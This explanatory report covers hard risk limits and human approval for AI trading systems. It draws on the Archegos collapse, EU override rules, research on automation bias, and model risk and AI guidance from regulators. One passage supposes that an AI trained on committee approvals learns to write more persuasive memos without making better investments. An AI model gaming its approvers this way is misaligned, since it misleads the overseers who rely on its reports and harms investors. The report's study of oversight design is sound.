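In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate on the swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The margin on each swap was also a fixed dollar amount. A $1 billion swap needed $75 million, enough to cover a 7.5% fall. If the shares doubled, the same $75 million would cover only a 3.75% fall. The bank had the right to ask for more margin, but it rarely insisted because it was afraid of losing the client.

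The bank's credit risk staff set two limits on Archegos. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate at the 95% confidence level of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. The other applied to the loss in a hypothetical market crash.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Severe crash | More than $600 million | $250 million |
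| 22 July 2020 | Severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Milder "Bad Week" | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

The last row reflects a change in how the risk was measured. By late August, Archegos was at nearly three and a half times its crash limit, and the risk staff agreed to use a milder scenario after the business side urged them to. On 1 September Archegos was at nearly twice the limit, and most of the apparent improvement probably came from the change of scenario. Archegos was still in breach, whereas JPMorgan's new model had removed the recorded breach.

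The bank had weakened the other limit earlier by revising its formula for potential exposure in January 2020. Staff came to distrust the results for all clients, so they gave little weight to a figure more than 25 times the limit. A limit is unlikely to restrain anyone if nobody believes the number it is based on, so staff who doubt a measure need to replace or repair it quickly.

The bank also loosened limits. According to the PRA, staff in the US negotiated and oversaw the swaps, but the bank booked them in British companies. In late 2020, while the bank was moving the swaps from one British company to another with more room for such exposures, a senior risk officer approved a temporary increase in the first company's limit. Archegos exceeded the second company's $800 million limit as soon as the move was complete.

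Early in 2021 the credit risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating and recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for a client with the new rating, so the increase needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer approved in February. They also doubled the crash limit to $500 million.

Meanwhile, talks about margin dragged on. The risk staff suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business side rejected this as "pretty much asking them to move their business" and asked for $750 million instead. Archegos agreed to $500 million, largely by reclassifying money it already held at the bank. In late February, the bank proposed margins that would rise with risk and initially require about $1.3 billion more. Archegos ignored the proposal.

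A senior oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 without setting a deadline, and did not return to the subject for nearly six months. On 8 March 2021 it decided to move Archegos to the new margins within a couple of weeks or, failing that, to request $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess margin. From 12 March it also let Archegos add $1.48 billion of net long positions, although at a much higher average margin of 21.2%. Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

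Both limits were soft in practice, because Archegos could keep adding positions while it was over them. A hard block on new long positions would have stopped this, but existing positions could still have grown in value. To address that growth, Credit Suisse also needed a deadline after which it would demand the margin or close the swaps. The bank found that its systems had identified the risks but staff had failed to act on them.

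No AI was involved in these decisions, but a fund whose AI is over a limit could end up in the same position if the AI can keep trading while people discuss its reasons. The AI's order should stay blocked until the discussion ends.

### Releasing a blocked order under EU rules

The EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires an investment firm to automatically block or cancel orders that could take it past its own risk thresholds. The firm can override a block only through a procedure that applies to a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it.

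Each condition rules out a common shortcut:

- Because the exception covers a specific trade, nobody can release all of the AI's orders in technology shares for a month.
- Because it is temporary, an approval given on Monday can't sit unused until the AI needs it in June.
- Because circumstances must be exceptional, a strong forecast alone is a poor reason. An AI that searches for good investments can produce one every week.
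- Because the risk function has to verify the request, the person authorising it can't rely only on figures from the AI or the trader.
- Because a designated individual authorises it, somebody has to answer for the decision.

The rule doesn't require the designated individual to be independent of the trade, so a firm could choose the portfolio manager who wants it. The temporary permission also covers only the order, so the fund could release the $18 million order in a minute and still have 18% in the company a year later. An override should therefore come with a date by which the holding must return to the cap.

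The European Commission also requires that, when a throttle on repeated trades disables an algorithm, only a designated staff member can turn it back on.

Software can enforce most of the conditions by issuing a single-use approval. For example, the approval might let the AI buy up to 180,000 of the company's shares at no more than $100 each before 4 p.m. that day. The software would compare the order with every term, release it if it complies, and then delete the approval. This would stop the AI from switching to another company or buying more shares than approved after a person had signed.

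An internal override can't waive a law or a promise to investors. Suppose the fund blocks purchases that would take a holding above 8%, although its mandate permits 10%. A designated person could release an order that takes a holding to 9%. But the $18 million purchase would break the mandate itself, so the fund can release it only if the mandate provides for such exceptions. An EU retail fund may not be able to release it at all.

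### How people review automated advice

All of these procedures depend on the people who verify and authorise the order. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system hasn't flagged. For example, an approver might accept the AI's mistaken forecast, or fail to notice a duplicate order because the software hadn't marked it.

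The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. These workers also had a reason to hurry, because they earned money by completing many tasks.

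Experts doing work like their own showed less bias. All four studies that found no bias tested such experts, and the survey reports much weaker evidence of bias in three others that tested them. This is encouraging for funds, because a portfolio manager knows the work and has a reputation to protect. But most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present, and the memo's central claim is also a prediction.

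*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of aviation, medical and military research, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. An approver who gets two requests a month can investigate both, but one who gets 60 in an eight-hour day has at most eight minutes for each and will probably start approving them without investigating.

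An explanation from the AI can make over-reliance worse. According to *Trusting the Tool*, an explanation helps when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that cites the company's accounts therefore helps a committee, but a detailed explanation of a forecast may only make the forecast look better supported than it is. *Trusting the Tool* also summarizes research in which people who used fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

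One remedy with experimental support is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An approver could write down the largest position they would accept in the company, and why, before opening the AI's memo. If they later changed their answer, the log would contain both versions and the reason for the change. The *International AI Safety Report* also suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. For a fund, that means showing approvers how the AI's earlier requests to exceed a limit turned out, including the ones they refused.

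Most of this research comes from outside finance, and much of it predates current AI models, so a fund cannot use it to reliably estimate how often its approvers would accept bad advice. The fund can measure this by mixing test requests with known errors into the real ones, while software keeps the test orders from reaching a broker. A small test gives only a rough error rate, but it would reveal an approver who accepts nearly everything.

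Bank of England and FSB executives suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

### What an approver can see that a limit can't

A limit uses only the facts its designers thought to include, which is still a strong argument for human approval. In early 2021, for example, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos became worried that it held the same positions at other banks. If those banks raised their margins too, Archegos might have to sell everything at once. The analyst told colleagues and superiors, and the risk staff recommended that the oversight committee discuss Archegos again.

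The analyst was right to worry. Shortly before it defaulted, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity. A limit based on one bank's own positions with Archegos could not have included its positions at other banks.

The analyst had noticed a reason to take less risk. Someone who can stop orders that have passed every check can only make a fund more cautious about what it buys, though they may reject some good trades or delay a useful sale. The power to release blocked orders is more dangerous, because releasing one by mistake can cause the loss that the limit was meant to prevent. A fund can reasonably let many people stop the AI's orders but very few release blocked ones.

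Sometimes a person knows a good reason to release a blocked order. Suppose the fund has 98,000 shares in a company, worth $100 each, or 9.8% of its $100 million. The company offers existing shareholders one new share at $80 for every ten they own, and they can't sell this right to anyone else. After the issue, each share should be worth about $98.18. If the fund buys its 9,800 new shares, its holding will be worth about $10.58 million, which is over the cap. If it doesn't, it loses about $178,000 because the new shares dilute the old ones.

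The decision doesn't depend on a forecast of the company's profits, and anyone can check the terms of the offer. The fund could avoid the breach by first selling about $584,000 of its old shares. An override makes sense only if the shares trade too thinly to sell before the offer closes, and it can require the fund to sell the excess within a few days. This case is a much better candidate for an exception than the AI's $18 million purchase, which would keep the fund far above its cap until the forecast came true.

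### Who should judge the $18 million request

Suppose the fund's mandate does allow exceptions, and the $18 million request goes to a designated person in the risk function. The fund could send this approver the AI's memo with a button marked "approve". The approver would then start from the AI's account of the company, including the scenarios the AI chose and its answers to objections. Even a careful approver might spend all their time checking what the memo contains and none looking for what it leaves out.

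The fund could instead withhold the memo and show the approver only the position's size after the trade (18%), the loss if the company fails ($18 million), and the number of days it would take to sell the shares. An approver who sees only this has no basis for an exception, because the pre-trade check has already used most of it to block the order. The approver should then refuse every time, so the fund wouldn't need one.

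To make a real decision, the approver needs separate evidence about the company. An analyst who hasn't read the memo could value the shares from the company's accounts and list what might go wrong. The analyst shouldn't use the AI model that made the recommendation, because it could repeat the same mistake and the approver might take the matching reports as independent agreement.

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much this could matter. The memo is right in 50 of 100 requests like this one. As before, the extra $8 million gains 4% of the fund if the memo is right and loses 8% if it is wrong.

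| What the approver sees | Right requests approved | Wrong requests approved | Average result per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's memo | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | −0.80% of the fund |
| Positions only | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Positions and an independent analysis | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | +0.36% |

The approver with the independent analysis turns down half of the good requests and still does best, because each wrong approval loses twice as much as a right one earns. But with only five more wrong approvals, 13 instead of eight, the fund would do better by refusing every request. The table also doesn't include the cost of the analysis.

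The memo may contain a fact that the analyst missed, such as a contract the company signed last week. The approver can read the memo after recording a first decision, or a colleague can pull out the checkable facts and leave out the forecasts.

### When the committee wants a higher cap

The manager may ask the committee to raise the cap to 20% instead of requesting an exception. If the committee reads a memo about one company and approves the increase the same day, the new cap will apply permanently to every company, though the members considered only one. If a different company fails next year, the fund could lose $20 million instead of $10 million.

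It is safer for the risk function to propose the change and for people with no stake in the trade to vote on it, with the new cap taking effect 30 days later. During those 30 days, the risk function lists the portfolios the new cap would permit. If the voters still want a 20% cap after seeing the list, they probably have a reason beyond one purchase.

The delay can be expensive. The fund can buy its first $10 million of shares immediately, so only the other $8 million has to wait. If the shares rise by 5% in those 30 days, the fund misses a gain of $400,000. It avoids the same loss if they fall by 5%. The delay seems reasonable for a cap that may stay in force for years, and the fund can use the override procedure in a real emergency.

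A tighter limit should take effect at once, at least for new purchases. Credit Suisse did roughly the opposite when it adopted a milder scenario within days but was still waiting for an answer on its plan for higher margins when Archegos defaulted. A fund can prevent some of this by refusing to loosen a limit or adopt a more lenient measure while it is in breach. If the old measure is wrong, the fund has to keep using it until the breach ends, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous when the measure overstates the risk.

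Giving the decision to people outside the trade helps only if they are willing to refuse. The head of the Credit Suisse unit that monitored Archegos day to day had previously covered it in a sales role, an obvious conflict of interest. But the credit risk staff, who were formally independent of the business side, also accepted the milder scenario and recommended the higher limits. They once supported a temporary increase partly because they shared the business side's worry that a sudden demand for margin might damage the client relationship.

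A fund's risk staff could feel similar pressure if everyone knows its AI has been making money. The fund can make it easier for them to refuse by keeping their pay separate from the AI's returns and letting them report directly to the board. It can also make the existing cap the default, so that the order stays blocked if the committee can't agree or runs out of time.

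## How hard limits fit existing risk management and supervision

Someone has to choose the number in a 10% concentration cap, test the software that enforces it, and answer to a supervisor for both. Banks and fund managers already have procedures for this, designed for human traders and statistical models. Most of these procedures also work for an AI with some changes.

### From the board's risk appetite to the cap

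Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that a firm's board is willing to take to reach its goals. Suppose the board of the company that manages the $100 million fund decides that one company's failure should cost the fund at most 7.5% of its value. The risk function can turn that into a cap with a simple formula:

cap = largest acceptable loss ÷ share of the holding lost in a failure.

If a failing company's shares lose 75% of their value, the cap is 7.5% ÷ 0.75, or 10%. If the shares lose everything, the cap is 7.5%. For bonds that still repay 40% after a default, the cap is 12.5%. The fund's 10% cap therefore fits the board's appetite for shares only if they lose no more than 75%, and a cautious committee would choose 7.5%. The AI shouldn't supply the loss assumption, because a slightly more optimistic one would let it buy more.

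The firm then needs limits at several levels. The 10% cap applies to everyone who trades for the fund, an internal limit of 8% might stop new purchases earlier, and the AI has its own allowance of $2 million a day. In a bank, the board's overall limit passes down through business lines to individual trading desks.

Desk limits often add up to more than the bank's overall limit, because desks rarely all lose money at once. For example, a bank willing to lose $45 million might let each of three desks lose up to $20 million. If all three start using the same AI, their positions may become similar, and they could lose the full $60 million together. The bank can cut each desk's limit to $15 million, or track combined losses and stop all three from adding risk before the total reaches $45 million.

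### Who owns a limit on an AI

Many financial firms divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, the second is risk management and compliance, and the third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

An AI that recommends or places trades belongs to the first line of defense, so the portfolio manager is accountable for what it does. A second AI that reviews the first one's memos doesn't count as a second line if the portfolio manager's team chose it and can change its instructions.

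For the example fund, the duties might look like this:

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Set the risk appetite | Board |
| Approve the 10% cap | Investment committee |
| Define the cap, propose its level and monitor it | Risk function |
| Run the AI and answer for its trades | Portfolio manager |
| Maintain the pre-trade software | Technology staff, who can't change the thresholds |
| Test the check after every change | Risk function |
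| Examine whether these arrangements work | Internal audit |

The risk function is responsible for explaining why the cap is set where it is and for noticing when it no longer suits the fund. The AI's developers may understand the system better, but they also want it to succeed. In its June draft, the FSB recommended that an AI be monitored after deployment by people who didn't design or develop it, and that firms record who is responsible at each stage.

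Internal audit can test a fixed cap more thoroughly than most controls. Applying the cap is arithmetic, so an auditor can write separate code, rerun every order the AI placed that year and compare the results. If the auditor instead checked a random sample of 60 out of 2,500 orders and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of the orders, or 125, could still have received the wrong result. When rerunning the orders, the auditor should also check some of the exposures against the custodian's records, because the auditor's code and the original program would give the same wrong answer if they used the same faulty data.

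A small fund manager may not have enough staff for three separate teams. It can hire an outside auditor and ask the custodian to calculate exposures independently, but it should at least prevent anyone whose bonus depends on the AI's returns from setting or changing the thresholds. Separate teams don't guarantee that limits are enforced. Credit Suisse's risk staff let Archegos stay over its limits for months.

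### What model risk management adds

Model risk is the potential for losses from decisions based on a model's output. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes how banks can manage this risk.

A bank first lists its models in an inventory and judges how much each one matters, based on its purpose and the size of the decisions it affects. The inventory would also show if three trading desks relied on the same AI. Validators then assess whether each model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what actually happened, and keep monitoring the model as markets and data change.

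The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. They say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. Banks therefore have some freedom in arranging their teams, though a reviewer who reports to the AI's developer would struggle to be independent.

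The regulators exclude generative AI from this guidance, but a fund could use the same steps for the AI that recommended the $18 million purchase. The first step is difficult because nobody can fully trace how a language model gets from a company's accounts to a recommendation. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing the model with others or measuring how its inputs affect its outputs.

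Comparing recommendations with results takes a long time. Suppose the AI picks 30 companies to beat the market over a year, and 18 of them do. If each company had an even and independent chance of beating it, an AI with no skill would do at least that well about 18% of the time. The FSB draft recommends benchmarking when there are too few results to judge by, preferably against a system that uses different data or methods, although two systems can agree and both be wrong.

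Validation can also miss a fault, and a concentration cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the mistake. Suppose the AI treats the one-off profit from selling a factory as regular income and therefore overvalues the company it recommends. When other investors see that the profit won't recur, the shares fall by 75%. The fund would lose 13.5% of its value if it had 18% of its assets in the company, but 7.5% if a cap had kept the holding to 10%.

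An issuer cap can't fix the AI's judgement. If a fault in the AI led the fund to put 10% into each of ten companies, and all ten fell by 30%, the fund would lose 30% without breaching the cap. Validation might prevent that loss, so a fund needs both validation and a cap.

Some limits, such as volatility ceilings and value-at-risk limits, also depend on models. A fund has to validate the estimates behind these limits before it can trust them, as JPMorgan found when its new model halved the reported risk.

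The Federal Reserve also treats limits as a safeguard when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. A fund could likewise cap a new AI's orders at $100,000 for the first few months, then raise the cap as evidence accumulates. The 10% concentration cap should stay in place afterwards, because the regulators acknowledge that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation.

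### American and British guidance on models

The main American text on this subject was SR 11-7, a guidance letter from 2011, until the Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, described above. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version of SR 11-7 in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank used a language model to recommend investments and a 10% cap to limit those recommendations, the guidance would cover neither. It would still cover any conventional statistical model used between the two, such as one that estimates the portfolio's volatility.

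SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Regulators expect banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls to apply to tools outside the guidance, such as AI agents.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that bankers now have to sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which could eventually lead to more specific guidance.

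The British equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that the Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2023 and that took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It predates the current interest in AI agents and doesn't specifically address generative or agentic AI.

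The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes methods whose outputs are qualitative. A language model's recommendation to buy shares could therefore count as the output of a model. The PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions. A plain 10% cap is probably too simple to qualify, but a program that combines dozens of limits might.

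An international bank could therefore be expected to validate an AI in London but have no model guidance for the same AI in New York. Validating it once to the British standard would be simpler than maintaining two procedures. Neither text applies to an ordinary fund manager outside a banking group, though such a manager could use either as a template.

### A portfolio that obeys every cap and is still wrong

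An investment can be within a concentration limit and still not suit the person whose money it is. In the EU and Britain, the duty of suitability requires a firm that gives personal investment advice or manages an individual's portfolio to consider the client's goals, finances, knowledge and ability to bear losses. American brokers have to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients a broader fiduciary duty. Trustees and managers of pension money generally have to invest prudently, with the care and skill of a sensible investor in their position.

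Suppose a client has $500,000 and needs $400,000 of it in ten months to buy a home. An AI proposes shares in 20 companies, with 5% in each and no more than 20% in any sector. The mandate caps each issuer at 10%, each sector at 30% and the HHI at 0.12, so the proposal meets every limit. But if the shares fall by 30%, the client will have only $350,000 and can't buy the home.

A better portfolio would put $400,000 into a government bond that matures before the purchase date and spread the other $100,000 over the same 20 companies. The table ignores interest, dividends and trading costs:

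| Portfolio | Largest issuer | HHI | Value if shares fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies at 5% | 5% | 0.05 | $350,000 |
| One government bond at 80%, 20 companies at 1% | 80% | 0.64 | $470,000 |

The second portfolio exceeds the HHI ceiling, and also the issuer cap unless the mandate exempts government debt. In this case, the limits block the suitable portfolio and allow the unsuitable one.

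The firm could add a limit for this client that requires at least $400,000 in cash or government bonds maturing before the home purchase, and exempt those bonds from the HHI ceiling. This limit would catch the AI's mistake, but only if someone had asked about the home and recorded the answer. It would also need updating if the client postponed the purchase or lost a job.

A compliant portfolio can also be unsuitable because of its costs, which concentration limits don't measure. If the AI chooses funds that charge 2% a year when nearly identical ones charge 0.1%, the client pays an extra $9,500 a year on $500,000.

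Prudence applies to how a decision is made as well as to its result. A trustee who lets an AI choose 20 companies and never asks why has made a poor decision even if the shares rise. The trustee can't defend a bad investment just by showing that it passed the caps, because they limit only the sizes of the holdings.

With a pooled fund, these duties fall on different people. The manager of the $100 million fund has to follow its mandate and act in its investors' interests, but doesn't normally assess each investor. An adviser who recommends the fund to the home buyer has to assess that buyer. The same 10% cap can therefore suit one investor in the fund and not another.

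When AI agents act for retail customers, these duties apply closer to the moment of trading. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes agents that could adjust a customer's portfolio when markets swing. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with the FCA ahead of customer trials. An agent might stay within all its limits while selling a customer's shares after every sharp fall, but that would be a bad strategy for someone saving for a retirement 20 years away.

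EU rules leave the firm fully responsible for assessing suitability when it automates some or all of the advice. The head of enforcement at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, takes a similar view of control failures and says he will never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused the problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

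### The FSB's final practices on AI agents

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 sound practices. They start with a firm's board and senior management, who should keep the firm's use of AI in line with its risk appetite, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

The FSB strengthened the parts on AI agents after consultation. CNA reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that closer oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the level of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

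The authority table for the $100 million fund already contains triggers of this kind, such as the $500,000 threshold for the AI's orders. These triggers add an approval step but don't replace the 10% cap.

The FSB's June draft had more detail on how to restrain agents. It suggested defining prohibited actions, requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, giving agents only the permissions they need, and preventing them from accessing payment systems directly. Of these, a prohibited action is closest to a hard limit, provided software outside the agent enforces the ban.

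The draft also suggested bringing in a person when the AI reports low confidence in its answer. That may help with ordinary uncertainty, but it won't catch cases where the AI is confidently wrong, so the main triggers for human review should be the order's size and type.

The draft also recommended using people's overrides to improve the AI. If a fund trains its AI on which requests the committee approved, the AI may learn to write more persuasive memos instead of recommending better investments. Training it on how the investments turned out would be safer, though those results take longer to arrive.

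The final version dropped a recommendation to adapt staff controls for agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, the FSB instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts. This is another reason to tie an AI's authority to a particular version, set of tools and prompts.

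The practices aren't binding, because the FSB's charter gives its decisions no legal force. The FSB also says in the draft that it doesn't intend to set an international standard. But national supervisors often draw on its work. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which analyzes the draft, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision.

### Hong Kong and the Bank of England

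Hong Kong has moved towards more specific guidance. In October the HKMA issued nine principles for banks' use of AI, replacing a set from 2019. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* groups them under accountability, resilience and trust. Accountability includes clear ownership and human oversight. Resilience includes failing safely, which for a pre-trade check means blocking an order when price data are missing.

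The HKMA also promised a discussion paper on supervising agents, covering a register of important agents and ways to intervene when one goes wrong. A register would make a shared allowance easier to enforce, because a fund can't add up the orders of agents it doesn't know about.

In November, The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor* reported that the HKMA had issued a consultation paper on agentic finance, asking the industry about uses, common technical standards and "Know Your Agent" measures, a phrase that echoes the "know your customer" checks banks make on clients. *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the HKMA has also launched Project SAGE, which explores safeguards for autonomous financial transactions. A consultation does not oblige firms to adopt a hard limit or an approval step.

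Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. Fixed caps may help those banks, since testing a cap costs far less than validating a language model. The banks would still have to understand the AI well enough to know which risks the cap does not control.

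Fund managers in Hong Kong answer to a different regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC). Its chief executive, Julia Leung, considers it unrealistic for humans to review every intermediate step, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The SFC plans to issue principles-based guidance that keeps people accountable throughout the workflow. Its survey of 20 large financial firms found that 30% already used agentic AI and another 25% were testing it, so some firms will have made many of these choices before the guidance arrives.

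Leung's point is reasonable for steps such as reading a company's accounts or comparing it with competitors. An agent might take 200 such steps before it proposes a trade, and reviewing each for one minute would take more than three hours. A person can skip most of them if the check tests every order that follows. The check wouldn't catch a mistake in step 40 that leads to a bad but permitted trade, so the fund should still inspect a sample of the steps.

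In a 2026 speech at Sintra, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed human oversight and market-wide kill switches. The speech is not binding. Market-wide kill switches concern a risk that no single fund can control. If 100 funds each have an AI that may trade $2 million a day, and all of them sell the same shares, they can sell $200 million in a day without any fund exceeding its limit.

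A market-wide switch could stop such selling, but it would be difficult to design. Regulators would need to identify which orders came from AIs and decide when to halt them. Stopping every AI would remove buyers as well as sellers, and could leave funds with only half of a paired trade complete. Exchanges can already pause trading in a share after a large price move, without identifying who or what sent the orders. A switch for AIs would need some advantage over these pauses, such as the ability to stop a faulty model used by many firms before it moves prices far.

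### Does the EU AI Act cover investment allocation?

The EU's AI Act is binding and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that can qualify. In financial services, these include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance, but not choosing investments or dividing a portfolio among them.

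The AI that proposed the 18% holding would therefore not be high-risk merely because it allocates money. An automated adviser would not be high-risk merely because it builds a profile of each client, since profiling affects this classification only for uses already on the list. A bank that also used the AI to decide whether a client could borrow against a portfolio would need to check the classification again, because that decision may involve assessing creditworthiness. The European Commission can also add uses to the list.

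Other parts of the Act can still apply, including the duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. But even its rules for high-risk systems don't limit how much a fund can invest in one company. They require people to be able to oversee a system, disregard its output and stop it. A fund could meet those requirements without a concentration cap.

### Binding rules, guidance and the industry's objection

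The instruments that most directly require hard limits are older than AI agents and apply to human traders too:

| Instrument | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU caps on retail funds | Binding | Limits at figures set by law |
| EU pre-trade rules and the American market access rule | Binding | Automatic blocks at levels the firm largely chooses |
| Suitability, best-interest and prudence duties | Binding | Proper conduct towards the client, with no set cap on one issuer |
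| EU AI Act | Binding | No hard limit or approval step for investment allocation as such |
| SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | No hard limit, and excludes generative and agentic AI |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Sound governance and validation, with no set limit on trades |
| FSB practices | Not binding | Recommends approval steps, with triggers chosen by the firm |
| HKMA principles of October 2026 | Supervisory guidance | Outcomes such as clear ownership and human oversight |
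| HKMA consultation of November 2026 | Proposal | Nothing yet |
| Breeden's speech | Not binding | Nothing |

The industry wants the newer texts to stay flexible. Responding to the FSB's draft in July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked for a principles-based, technology-neutral approach that is proportionate to the risk, and opposed turning the practices into prescriptive rules. GFMA represents large banks and other financial firms, which would bear the cost of such rules.

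There is a good argument against regulators setting one dollar limit for all firms. Suppose a regulator required human approval for every AI order above $1 million. That would be 10% of a $10 million fund but only 0.01% of a $10 billion fund, whose staff might receive hundreds of requests a day and approve them without reading them. A firm could also split its orders to stay below the threshold. If the rule covered only language models, it might also miss an older trading algorithm that could cause the same loss.

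Flexible rules can also leave gaps. Citigroup had to have appropriate trading limits, but its London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value until after the 2022 accident. A firm that chooses its own triggers can set them so high that they never apply, and a supervisor may not find out until the AI's recommendations have lost money.

A regulator could avoid both problems by specifying which quantities need a hard limit and letting each firm set the figures. For an AI that trades by itself, these quantities might include exposure to one issuer, total orders per day and total borrowing. The firm would have to justify its figures to the supervisor, prove that the AI can't change them, and report every override. This would extend what EU firms already do for trading algorithms, and it would apply equally well to a language model or a spreadsheet.
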